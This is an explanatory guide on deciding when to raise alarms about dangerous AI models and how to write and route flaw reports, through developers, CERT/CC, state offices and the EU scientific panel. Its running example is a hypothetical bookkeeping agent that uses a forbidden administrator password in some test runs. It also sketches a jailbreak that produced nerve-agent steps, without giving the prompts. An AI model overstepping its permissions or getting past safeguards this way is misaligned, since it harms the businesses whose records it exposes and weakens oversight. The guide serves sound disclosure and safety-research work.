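If missing a real danger would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for raising an alarm is a 1/21 probability of danger, or about 5%. A researcher who follows this rule will often raise alarms that are probably false. At the threshold, 20 alarms would be false for every one that was real, and together those 20 would do as much harm as missing the one real danger.

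Doctors use the same rule when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's original version, in which a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the formula above.

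L should include only the harm that an alarm could prevent, just as B in the medical version includes only the harm that treatment prevents. If no official has the power to act, L may be small even when the model is very dangerous.

### Requesting records or withdrawing a model

Asking a company for information should require much less evidence than withdrawing its model, because a mistaken request does far less harm.

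Suppose a missed fault would cost $10 million and withdrawing a sound model would cost $5 million. If officials could only withdraw the model or do nothing, they should withdraw it when the probability of a fault exceeded 5/15, or 33%.

Now suppose they can also ask for the company's logs, at a cost of $50,000. The logs would reveal 90% of real faults but would wrongly suggest a fault in 2% of sound models, and officials would withdraw any model whose logs pointed to a fault. In millions of dollars, the expected cost of asking is:

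0.05 + p × 0.1 × 10 + (1 − p) × 0.02 × 5

Doing nothing has an expected loss of 10p, so asking for the logs is better once p exceeds about 1.6%. Withdrawing the model immediately has an expected loss of 5(1 − p), so it becomes better than asking once p exceeds about 82%. Between 1.6% and 82%, officials should ask for the logs first.

*Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains that doctors have the same three options. They can rule out the disease, investigate further, or treat without more tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* applies the two thresholds between these options to tuberculosis, for which the final test is often imperfect.

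Requesting logs is less attractive when waiting for them allows more harm. If 30% of the harm would occur while officials waited, they should withdraw the model immediately once the probability that it is dangerous exceeded about 56%.

### How likely is the danger?

People often overestimate the probability that a flagged model is dangerous because they ignore how rare dangerous models are. Suppose 1% of models have a severe fault, and a test flags 80% of the faulty models and 5% of the sound ones. A flagged model then has only about a 14% chance of being faulty, because sound models are so much more common that they make up most of those flagged. Someone who looks only at the 5% false-positive rate may wrongly put the chance at 95%.

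Of 10,000 models, 100 would be faulty and the test would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 495 of the 9,900 sound models. Only 80 of the 575 flagged models would be faulty, so a model that tests positive once has about a 14% probability of being faulty.

A second positive result from an independent test sharply raises the probability that the model is faulty, to about 72%. The second test would flag 64 of the 80 faulty models and about 25 of the 495 sound ones.

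The second test adds much less evidence if it shares a flaw with the first. Suppose half of the sound models that failed the first test would also fail the second, because both tests use the same confusing instruction. The second test would flag about 248 sound models along with the 64 faulty ones, so a model that failed both tests would have only about a 21% chance of being faulty.

At a threshold of 5%, a single positive result is enough for an alarm, although about six in seven such alarms would be false. The same result would not justify withdrawing the model in the example above, even if officials could not get the logs.

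### The bookkeeping agent

The hypothetical bookkeeping agent used a forbidden credential in 9 of 200 runs, so its true rate in these tests is plausibly between 2.4% and 8.3%. The researcher still has to estimate the probability that the agent has a severe fault in real offices.

With the invented figures from the last example, that probability is about 14%. If missing the fault would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the researcher should warn someone who can ask the company for its records of login attempts.

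The 1% is the weakest figure in this calculation, because nobody knows how many office agents have such a fault. The probability after one positive result would be 1.6% if only 0.1% of agents had the fault, and 64% if 10% did. The researcher can avoid choosing a figure by calculating how common the fault must be to justify an alarm. Here, at least one agent in about 320 must have it. An official who doubts the 1% may still accept that the fault is at least this common.

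Another 200 runs of the same tasks would narrow the range but would not be an independent test. If the instructions were ambiguous, the agent might misread them every time. It would be better for another researcher to write new tasks with a different forbidden resource and grade them separately.

The 5% threshold is also unrelated to the 5% level commonly used for statistical significance. A significance test assumes that there is no harm and checks whether the data are inconsistent with that assumption. It does not give the probability of harm. *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* (Adelman, 2004) proposes equivalence testing, which instead assumes harm and requires evidence that a product is safe. For the bookkeeping agent, the company might have to show that the whole plausible range of failure rates was below 2%. By the Wilson formula, that would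 take about 190 runs without a failure.

### What false alarms cost

A false alarm takes up time that officials could have spent on a real danger. The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, lost time this way when people began sending them worthless bug reports written by AI. Before 2025, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, more than 15% of the security reports the project received described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. If each report took two hours to check, the time spent for every real vulnerability would have risen from about 13 hours to more than 40.

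Stenberg (2026) says in *High-Quality Chaos* that the project stopped paying for valid reports on February 1, 2026 because of the junk reports. By April, the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities was back to 15% to 16%, although almost all the senders were using AI. Ending the payments may have discouraged careless senders, but AI tools were also improving, so the recovery does not show how much the payments had contributed to the junk.

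Better reports did not reduce the workload. Stenberg said in May that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, in a post quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026). In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The developers confirmed five, all of low severity, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. A regulator could face the same problem, because even accurate warnings about minor faults can delay its work on a serious one.

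False alarms can also harm the company. It may lose customers or investors, and it has to pay staff and lawyers to respond. The harm to society may be smaller, because customers can switch to a competitor. Hansen and Tickner suggest in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that a mistaken US warning label on the sweetener saccharin encouraged the development of alternatives.

False alarms may also make people stop believing later warnings. Between 1986 and 2004, tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether residents of the southeastern United States took shelter. The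 residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. A regulator's staff would probably keep better track of who had sent them false alarms, so a researcher's reputation may suffer more than a weather service's.

Finally, publicity can help people misuse a model, for example by showing them a working jailbreak. This cost, unlike the others, arises even when the alarm is correct. If it is K, the threshold becomes:

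p > (C + K) / (C + L)

If L is 20 times C, a K equal to C would raise the threshold from about 5% to about 10%. Since October 2026, curl's developers have handled minor vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. The project still handles serious vulnerabilities privately.

### The MMR vaccine scare

The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine shows how much harm a false alarm can do when it goes straight to the public. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* says that Wakefield made much stronger claims at a press conference and that the study's data were fabricated. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that lawyers for parents suing vaccine manufacturers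 had funded some of his research.

The British government quickly told parents that the vaccine was safe, but vaccination rates still fell, to as low as 58% in some areas, according to *Parents' champions vs. vested interests*. *Measles resurgence in England* (Hani, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national rate fell below 80%. Several measles outbreaks followed between 2000 and 2013, mostly among children who had missed the vaccine during the scare. Hani and colleagues link England's much larger outbreak in 2023 and 2024 mainly to low vaccination in poor areas and a more recent decline in uptake, rather than to the scare.

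Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support for the claim in 2004, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. By then, large studies had repeatedly found no link.

Because the study was fraudulent, we can learn little from it about how often honest researchers raise false alarms. But an honest researcher could do similar harm by publicly presenting a small, uncontrolled study as proof. Parents acted on the claim before anyone had checked it. The regulators were not at fault, since they never restricted the vaccine.

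### How often are alarms false?

Critics of precaution often argue that it leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen and Tickner looked for examples in books, articles and websites, and interviewed experts from industry, universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had described as a false alarm or needless regulation, then checked the scientific evidence on each.

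Four cases met the definition of a false alarm, which required that regulators had acted on the suspected risk and that later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | MMR vaccine |
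| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a feared swine flu epidemic in the United States in 1976, the supposed danger to consumers from irradiated food, and a corn disease that did less damage than officials expected.

This is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms, but it is a poor estimate of how often warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner did not take a random sample of warnings. Their definition also excludes the MMR scare because regulators did not act, although that false alarm did far more harm than the label on saccharin. More than a third of the cases remained uncertain, and if all 32 of those risks proved not to exist, the number of false alarms could rise from four to 36.

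Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that an earlier paper based on the same 88 cases used criteria that could classify a risk as real even if nobody had shown any harm. For example, the earlier paper treated an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin's feared risks were real. It also treated some statistical associations as proof of cause. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they published their full list and remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

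The swine flu case shows that raising an alarm can be reasonable even if it turns out to be false. After an outbreak among soldiers in New Jersey, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Flu pandemics had cost the United States about $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. Under the threshold rule, a 2% to 3% chance of a pandemic would have justified the spending if the vaccine could have prevented losses on that scale.

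The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the program over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation.

An adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The advisory committee never properly discussed this. Some officials thought distribution would take too long, which was a serious objection, but the option still deserved to be compared with immediate vaccination. Like requesting a company's logs, storing the vaccine might have let officials prepare for the danger without the full consequences of a false alarm.

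### Warning early or waiting for stronger evidence

The economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk does far more harm than raising a false alarm, which only deprives people of a product's modest benefits. Supporters of the precautionary principle, which favors acting against serious threats before the evidence is conclusive, also appeal to fairness. As Adelman explains, a missed danger harms its victims, while needless regulation mainly burdens the industry that created the suspected risk. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticizes scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

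A study of volcanoes supports the argument for early warning. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting method on past eruptions, including one that killed 63 people on Mount Ontake in Japan in 2014. They calculated that acting on its forecasts could have reduced losses there by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms. But they calculated this in hindsight from a single eruption, and assumed that people would keep obeying the warnings.

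The case for warning early about an AI model is stronger when the harm could be irreversible. A company can restore a withdrawn model within days, but nobody can recall model weights once people have copied them. An alarm before a company releases the weights could prevent far more harm than one afterward, when officials could do little except help people prepare.

Others worry that weak claims will lead to bad rules. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, point out that a policy of erring on the side of caution can rely on hidden assumptions, such as that false alarms don't take resources away from other work, or that people can give up a suspect product without creating serious new risks. Nitrites in cured meat, for example, can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. US regulators required lower levels of nitrites and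 an added ingredient that blocks the carcinogens from forming, rather than a ban.

Withdrawing an AI model could involve a similar trade-off. The scanning service that sent curl 40 false or exaggerated claims also found one of the project's worst vulnerabilities in years. A rule that stopped criminals from using such a tool might also stop developers from using it. Early evidence can also mislead lawmakers about what needs regulating. The 2023 classroom exercise on pandemics had no comparison group, and the later trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI on its core laboratory tasks.

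Both sides have a good case because they are usually thinking of different official actions. People who favor warning early are right about private warnings and requests for records, which do little harm if the danger turns out not to be real. Skeptics are right to ask for independent tests and a study of what people would lose when the proposed action is a withdrawal or a new law.

There is also a dispute over whether scientists should weigh the harm a mistake could cause. According to the "argument from inductive risk", they have to, because the more harmful a mistake would be, the more evidence they need before accepting a claim. MacGillivray (2019) rejects this argument and defends risk assessment free of such value judgments. An outside researcher can partly follow this advice by reporting the evidence and letting the official choose the threshold for action. But the researcher must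 still decide whether to send the warning, which requires some view of the harm that a false alarm or a missed danger could cause.

### Reducing the cost of mistakes

A false alarm does less harm if the researcher raises it privately, because it is less likely to frighten away customers or teach criminals a jailbreak. If privacy reduced that harm from a twentieth of the harm of a missed danger to a hundredth, the probability of danger needed to justify a warning would fall from about 5% to 1%. But the recipient may ignore the warning or, like Volkswagen, use the time to hide the problem.

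Stating a probability and the assumptions behind it also helps, because an official who reads "about 14%, if 1% of agents have this fault" can replace the 1% with a better figure and is less likely to treat the warning as proof. Hansen and Tickner concluded from the swine flu and saccharin cases that scientists should be open about their disagreements instead of implying a consensus.

Independent replication before publication can change the decision. In the example of the faulty models, a second positive result raises the probability from 14% to 72%, while a negative one lowers it to about 3%, below the threshold for an alarm. If the harm may already be happening, the researcher can warn an official privately while someone else repeats the test.

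When a warning turns out to be wrong, the researcher should quickly tell everyone who received it. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness can reduce skepticism and increase trust in the message and its source. A correction is easier if the original warning included the full method, as Valisure's petition on ranitidine did. The correction should also say which parts of the warning still stand, so that officials don't abandon a valid concern because of one wrong number.

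## Writing the report and choosing who receives it

A researcher who decides to raise an alarm must write up the evidence so that a busy stranger can check it, then find someone who can act on it. Many people don't do this. Longpre (2025), in the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, said that people who find a flaw in an AI system tend to tell nobody, email one company or post it on social media.

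### What a usable report contains

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard report for flaws in general-purpose AI, borrowing from software security. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, lists the report's main fields: the system, the relevant times, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw is in a model's replies, they recommend adding how often relevant prompts produce it.

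The system field should include more than the model's name. For *FLARE-AI*, an open-source reporting tool that grew out of the proposal, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the reporter's location, and whether the reporter used the website, the API or another company's product. Most of the existing forms collected only the model's name. Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had already published the flaw or soon would, since that affects how fast they must act, but only two of the 12 systems included that question.

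An official also needs to know what the researcher did not test. Otherwise, the official may apply a result from one version of a model and one set of tasks to everything the company sells. The *FLARE-AI* comparison covers about 30 kinds of information, including the reporter's connection to the system, but has no separate category for untested conditions. The researcher should add that category to the report and disclose any financial or professional interest in the outcome.

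Longer reports are easier to investigate but take more work to write. OpenAI's bug bounty form had seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI, had 53. FLARE-AI requires six and offers up to 30. Security researchers tested early versions of the FLARE-AI form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and its team fixed what confused them. Nobody has yet measured whether such reports lead to faster repairs.

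### A specimen report

The researcher who tested the hypothetical bookkeeping agent could write this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Example Clerk 2.1, through the company's API, from Canada, with default settings, November 9–11, 2026 |
| Claim | The agent sometimes uses an administrator's password that its instructions forbid it to use |
| Steps to reproduce | Load the attached fake business. Ask the agent to match the month's payments to the invoices, a few of which are locked. Start each run in a new session. Count every attempt to log in as the administrator, successful or not |
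| Rate and uncertainty | 9 of 200 runs, or 4.5% (95% interval: 2.4% to 8.3%). There were ten runs on each of 20 tasks, and the nine failures came from seven tasks |
| Severity | Potentially high, because the agent could change or expose a real firm's financial records. The test put no real accounts at risk, and the author knows of no victims |
| Who is affected | Businesses that let the agent open folders containing passwords, and their clients |
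| Not tested | Real offices, other versions, other wordings of the ban. Nobody else has repeated the test |
| Author's interests | The author works at a university, spent $100 on the test, and has no financial stake in the company or its competitors |
| Disclosure | Sent to the company on November 16, 2026. Planned publication: February 14, 2027 |
| Request | Please check how often the agent has tried to use forbidden credentials in customers' offices, and in how many sessions it had the chance |

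The request gives the recipient a next step that takes little effort. The researcher asks for the number of sessions so that the company can calculate a rate. In a copy for an official, the researcher could add the estimated probability of a severe fault and the assumptions behind it.

### The public summary and the restricted annex

Nothing in the specimen would help a criminal much, so the researcher could eventually publish all of it. But the details of a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions could help someone cause harm, so the researcher should split a report on one into a public summary and an annex for the few people who need to repeat the test.

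The summary might read: "A disguised request produced correct instructions for one step in making a nerve agent in 14 of 200 attempts, while a plain request never did. Two chemists graded the replies." It would also give the model's version, the dates, the limits of the test and the researcher's interests. The annex would contain the prompts, the full replies and the chemists' notes. Those notes may be the most dangerous part, since a reader could learn from them which of the model's instructions to trust. Even naming the type of disguise could help others reconstruct the jailbreak, so the researcher should leave it out of the summary at least until the developer has fixed the problem.

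Readers of the summary can't check the annex, but the researcher can publish its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who later receives the annex can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed, though this doesn't show that its contents are true.

Before sending an annex, the researcher should find out who else will see it. For example, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* has a box for private comments that the center does not publish or share with companies, but the center makes no such promise about the main description. Sexual images of children should never go in an annex. FLARE-AI begins with a question about such material and, if the answer is yes, directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting a report.

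### Who can receive a report

The table compares the main recipients as of December 2026, apart from the EU's expert panel.

| Recipient | May outsiders report? | What it can do | Must it reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Fix or withdraw the model | No general duty, but its own policy may promise a reply |
| A bug bounty | Yes, if the program is open to them and covers the flaw | Pay the reporter and pass the flaw to the developer | Depends on the program's rules |
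| CERT/CC | Yes, under a pseudonym if they wish | Coordinate repairs and publish, but not order a fix | It acknowledges reports but may decline a case |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now CAISSI) | It advertises no public channel | Test models under voluntary agreements | No known duty |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unclear | Test models with developers' cooperation | No known duty |
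| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, about critical safety incidents | Review reports and pass them to other authorities | No |
| New York's RAISE Act office | Yes, about critical safety incidents, once the law takes effect in January 2027 | Review and pass on reports, write rules | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, about some AI systems, but not about breaches of the rules for models | Test models, demand information, impose fines | It gives a reference number and says if a complaint is outside its remit |
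| The press | Yes | Investigate and publish | No |

Developers often have several channels for reports, and a report sent to the wrong one may not be acted on. For instance, OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* form accepts copyright complaints but directs people with security reports to a separate process. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have said that bug bounties could help against attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But some bounties require a non-disclosure agreement, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.

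CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the repair of software flaws. Its *Submitting a case* explains that the reporter gets an email with a tracking number, and the staff then decide whether to take the case. The center gives the reporter's contact details to the companies involved unless the reporter objects. CERT/CC is a good choice for a flaw that resembles a software vulnerability, such as an agent misusing passwords. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sponsors the center but planned to accept reports only through its own platform, VINCE-NT, after November 17, 2026.

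NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the renamed US AI testing center as industry's main point of contact with the government and lists no way for the public to report a dangerous model. A researcher can still write to the center's staff, who evaluate cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and could repeat a test. Under a bill introduced in June 2026, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, NIST would set up a voluntary reporting program and a national database of AI flaws. The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, in *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, describes the program as one for developers, so it might do little for outsiders.

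The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the British institute's collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The institute therefore could not force a company to respond to an outsider's finding.

In California, anyone can confidentially report a critical safety incident through the state portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Under the text of SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved a model's use inside the company. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. It can forward reports to the governor, the legislature, federal officials and state agencies, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records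 law.

SB 53 mostly limits critical safety incidents to events involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. A test result like the one in the specimen does not qualify. A researcher who thinks a company has broken its safety framework should write to California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53.

New York's system will be similar. Its new office will be in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*. The insurance publisher IRMI reports that this office, too, "may" review reports from the public. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

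The EU AI Office has the strongest powers in the table, but an outside scientist may not be able to use any of its three complaint channels to report that a model developer has breached its duties. Anyone willing to give their name can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* to allege that certain AI systems break the law. These include most products a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. But the tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out model developers' duties, including the duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks from the most capable models. Only "downstream providers", companies that build their own products on someone else's model, can file a formal complaint about those breaches. The third channel accepts anonymous reports,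 but only from people with a professional connection to a provider.

An academic who finds that a model itself poses such a risk therefore fits none of the three. They can write to the AI Office informally, try to persuade the expert panel, or take the evidence to a downstream provider. The provider may hesitate to file a complaint because it depends on the developer, which can read the complaint while preparing its defense.

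Journalists can sometimes get answers when researchers can't, as Reuters did from Meta about its chatbot rules. But publicity makes a false alarm more harmful.

### Should the developer hear first?

In software security, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the responsible company first and publishes after an agreed time. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* for extending this practice to AI flaws that are not security bugs, because people were reporting such flaws ad hoc.

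It makes sense to send the report to the developer first, because the developer is usually the only party that can fix a hosted model, and publishing immediately would let criminals learn of the flaw before it is fixed. The developer may also find a mistake in the test. For example, the company behind the bookkeeping agent might show that the researcher overlooked a setting that gave the agent permission to log in.

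Critics object that a company can use the time to protect itself. Volkswagen spent more than a year giving regulators false explanations. An AI developer can also close the researcher's account or threaten a lawsuit, particularly if it offers no safe harbor. Once it changes a hosted model, the flaw may be impossible to reproduce, a problem *FLARE-AI* warns about for online services in general. The developer could also block the exact prompts in the report without fixing the underlying fault.

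Researchers can guard against much of this. They should save complete records before contacting anyone and keep a few test tasks out of the report, so that if the company later announces a fix, they can check whether it works on examples the company has not seen. They should also state a publication date at the start. Longpre and colleagues cite research which found that disclosure greatly sped up companies' repairs to ordinary software, so a deadline probably helps.

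The common 90-day disclosure period may be too long for some AI flaws. CPO Magazine reports that organizations are preparing for attackers with AI tools to find vulnerabilities at "machine speed". If criminals are likely to find a jailbreak within days, keeping it secret for three months mainly prevents users from protecting themselves. A flaw that requires retraining to fix may justify a longer delay, provided the developer shows progress.

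For most findings, a sensible order is to save the records, have someone else repeat the test, send the developer the full report, and publish the summary on the stated date. If the developer doesn't respond within a week or two, the researcher can go to a coordination center or an authority without waiting for the deadline. The bookkeeping researcher should follow this order, with CERT/CC as the second recipient, because there is no sign that the company is hiding the fault and only the company can count the forbidden logins.

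Going to the authority first is defensible when the warning accuses the developer of breaking the law or concealing a danger. Advance notice would give the company a chance to destroy evidence, while an authority may be able to order it to preserve its records, as the European Commission did with X over Grok. Going to the authority first also makes sense when the developer has ignored or threatened people who reported similar problems, or when it can't repair the flaw because others have already copied the model's weights. If someone's life is in immediate danger, the researcher should call the police or another emergency service, because nobody is required to read reports that members of the public send to California's portal.

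The drawback of telling an authority first is that officials can't repair a model, so the flaw stays unfixed until someone tells the developer. The researcher should ask the authority how soon the developer can be told. If there is no sign of concealment, telling both on the same day is often better. A company that gets no notice may complain about that as well as the findings, as the dispute over the wiki report showed.

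### Flaws that affect several developers

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. A flaw in a single model can also spread to dozens of products built on the same technology, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Telling only one developer leaves the others exposed, and there is little evidence that AI companies pass such reports to their competitors.

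*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling out forms to report a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. FLARE-AI lets the reporter write one report and choose who gets it. But when it launched in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organizations, so reporters had to send the rest themselves. It also doesn't format reports for regulators such as the AI Office.

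Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, reported two concerns from Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence. Systems like this can attract a flood of minor reports, and they need the backing of credible organizations. Both concerns are serious, given how many hours curl's developers lost to worthless reports. If a report is easier to send to a dozen recipients, a bad one can also more easily waste the time of a dozen teams.

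Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 companies had a 2% chance of leaking the annex, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. The researcher should therefore test each model separately, report the counts for each, and send the annex only to developers whose models failed. They should all get the same publication date, because one company's early announcement could reveal the flaw while others are still working on it. If they can't agree on a date, a coordination center can suggest one. CERT/CC already gives the companies and the reporter a shared online space for each case.

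### Replication and joint signatures

Before contacting an official, the researcher can ask another group to repeat the test from the written steps, using its own account and without knowing the original result. If the second group can't follow the steps, an official probably couldn't either. The group should also write some new tasks.

Independent checking was done on a larger scale at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, where participants reported a model's flaws with statistical evidence and an independent panel settled disputes over the reports. *FLARE-AI* cites the event as proof that structured outside testing is feasible, but the participants had detailed documents about what the model was supposed to do, which outside researchers may lack.

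Joint signatures add less than a replication, because ten people who have only read a report can all miss the same error. The report should therefore state whether each signatory ran the test, graded the replies, checked the statistics or just read the draft. Signatures help most when the signatories have different expertise or opposing interests. A chemist's signature on the weapons example would show an official that someone qualified had judged the instructions, and a report signed by a researcher who usually defends the company would be hard to dismiss as hostile. An established institution can also sign on behalf of a researcher who wants to stay anonymous, so that officials have someone to call with questions.

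## How the European Union's expert panel can trigger a review

An academic who finds that a general-purpose AI model poses a large-scale risk may be able to persuade the EU's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to send the AI Office a qualified alert. This is a formal warning that the office must process within two weeks. The academic cannot report the risk through the office's complaint channels.

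### Grounds for an alert

Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, the panel may send an alert when it "has reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, so the panel does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. But the risk has to be concrete, so a general worry that models are getting better at hacking is not enough. It also has to be "at Union level", which Article 90 does not define. A jailbreak that gives anyone in Europe correct instructions for a nerve agent is a much better candidate than nine forbidden logins by the hypothetical bookkeeping agent. A researcher reporting those logins would first have to show that the fault came from the general-purpose model underneath the product and affected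 many European businesses.

The second ground requires no evidence of harm. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, considering factors such as its size and number of users. The developer then has to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. An alert on this ground could therefore bring a model under rules that its developer had avoided.

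Outside researchers can sometimes estimate the amount of calculation themselves. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token of training text:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 300 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the formula counts only the weights used. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can count them, but the number of tokens usually comes from the developer. The estimate could give the panel reason to suspect that the model is above the threshold, and the AI Office could then ask for the training records.

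An alert must give a contact point at the developer, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and any other information the panel considers relevant, which can include evidence it has gathered itself. Article 90 does not require privileged access, so black-box results can support an alert.

### Votes and information requests

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out the detailed procedure. Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative, but each further step needs more support.

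| Step | Members who must agree | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare an alert | No minimum | Nobody |
| Ask for a hearing to gather evidence | 3 | The panel's chair |
| Ask for a company's documents | 20 (one-third) | The AI Office |
| Send an alert | 31 (a simple majority) | The AI Office, by closing it |

An alert needs a majority of all the panel's members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If 15 members were absent, an alert would need votes from 31 of the other 45, or 69%. The panel's rules of procedure must cover voting by silence, in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used that method for alerts, absences would matter much less.

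To get company documents, the panel member leading a task (the rapporteur) must explain why the panel can't do the task without them and show that it is asking for no more than it needs. The AI Office decides within two weeks and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and two contributors can see the documents, for a limited time. The office can still deny them access if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk.

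Members who start an alert on their own initiative may need the Commission's cooperation before they can request documents, because the Commission appoints rapporteurs. The Commission also pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they would have to prepare the alert unpaid.

### Getting outside evidence to the panel

The simplest way for an outside scientist to reach the panel is to write to a member with relevant expertise. The Commission publishes the members' names, careers and declared interests. A good submission would contain the same information as the reports described in the previous section and explain why the risk is concrete and affects the EU as a whole. The member could then check the evidence, discuss it with colleagues and propose an alert.

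The other way is a hearing, which the chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organize if at least three members request one. The Commission must publish who participated and the conclusions, so a hearing suits evidence that is safe to share, such as a comparison of several companies' safety reports. A scientist with a working jailbreak should keep the prompts out of the hearing and first ask a panel member how to send them securely, because the secure interface for alerts is reserved for the panel.

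An outside scientist has no right to an answer from the panel. Neither Article 90 nor the Implementing Regulation entitles members of the public to submit evidence, speak at a hearing or learn what the panel decided, whereas someone who petitions the US car safety regulator is entitled to a decision. Even a helpful panel member may be unable to say what happened, because members must not disclose confidential information from their work. The scientist should therefore set a date for taking the evidence to someone else if there is no visible progress.

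### What the Commission can do after an alert

The AI Office evaluates the alert and decides whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act or close the alert. The two-week period begins only when the alert is complete. If the office asks for more information before deciding, the alert counts as incomplete until the information arrives. The panel can correct or withdraw an alert, so it has a formal way to limit the damage from a false alarm.

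The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can ask a developer for the documents the Act requires developers to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first.

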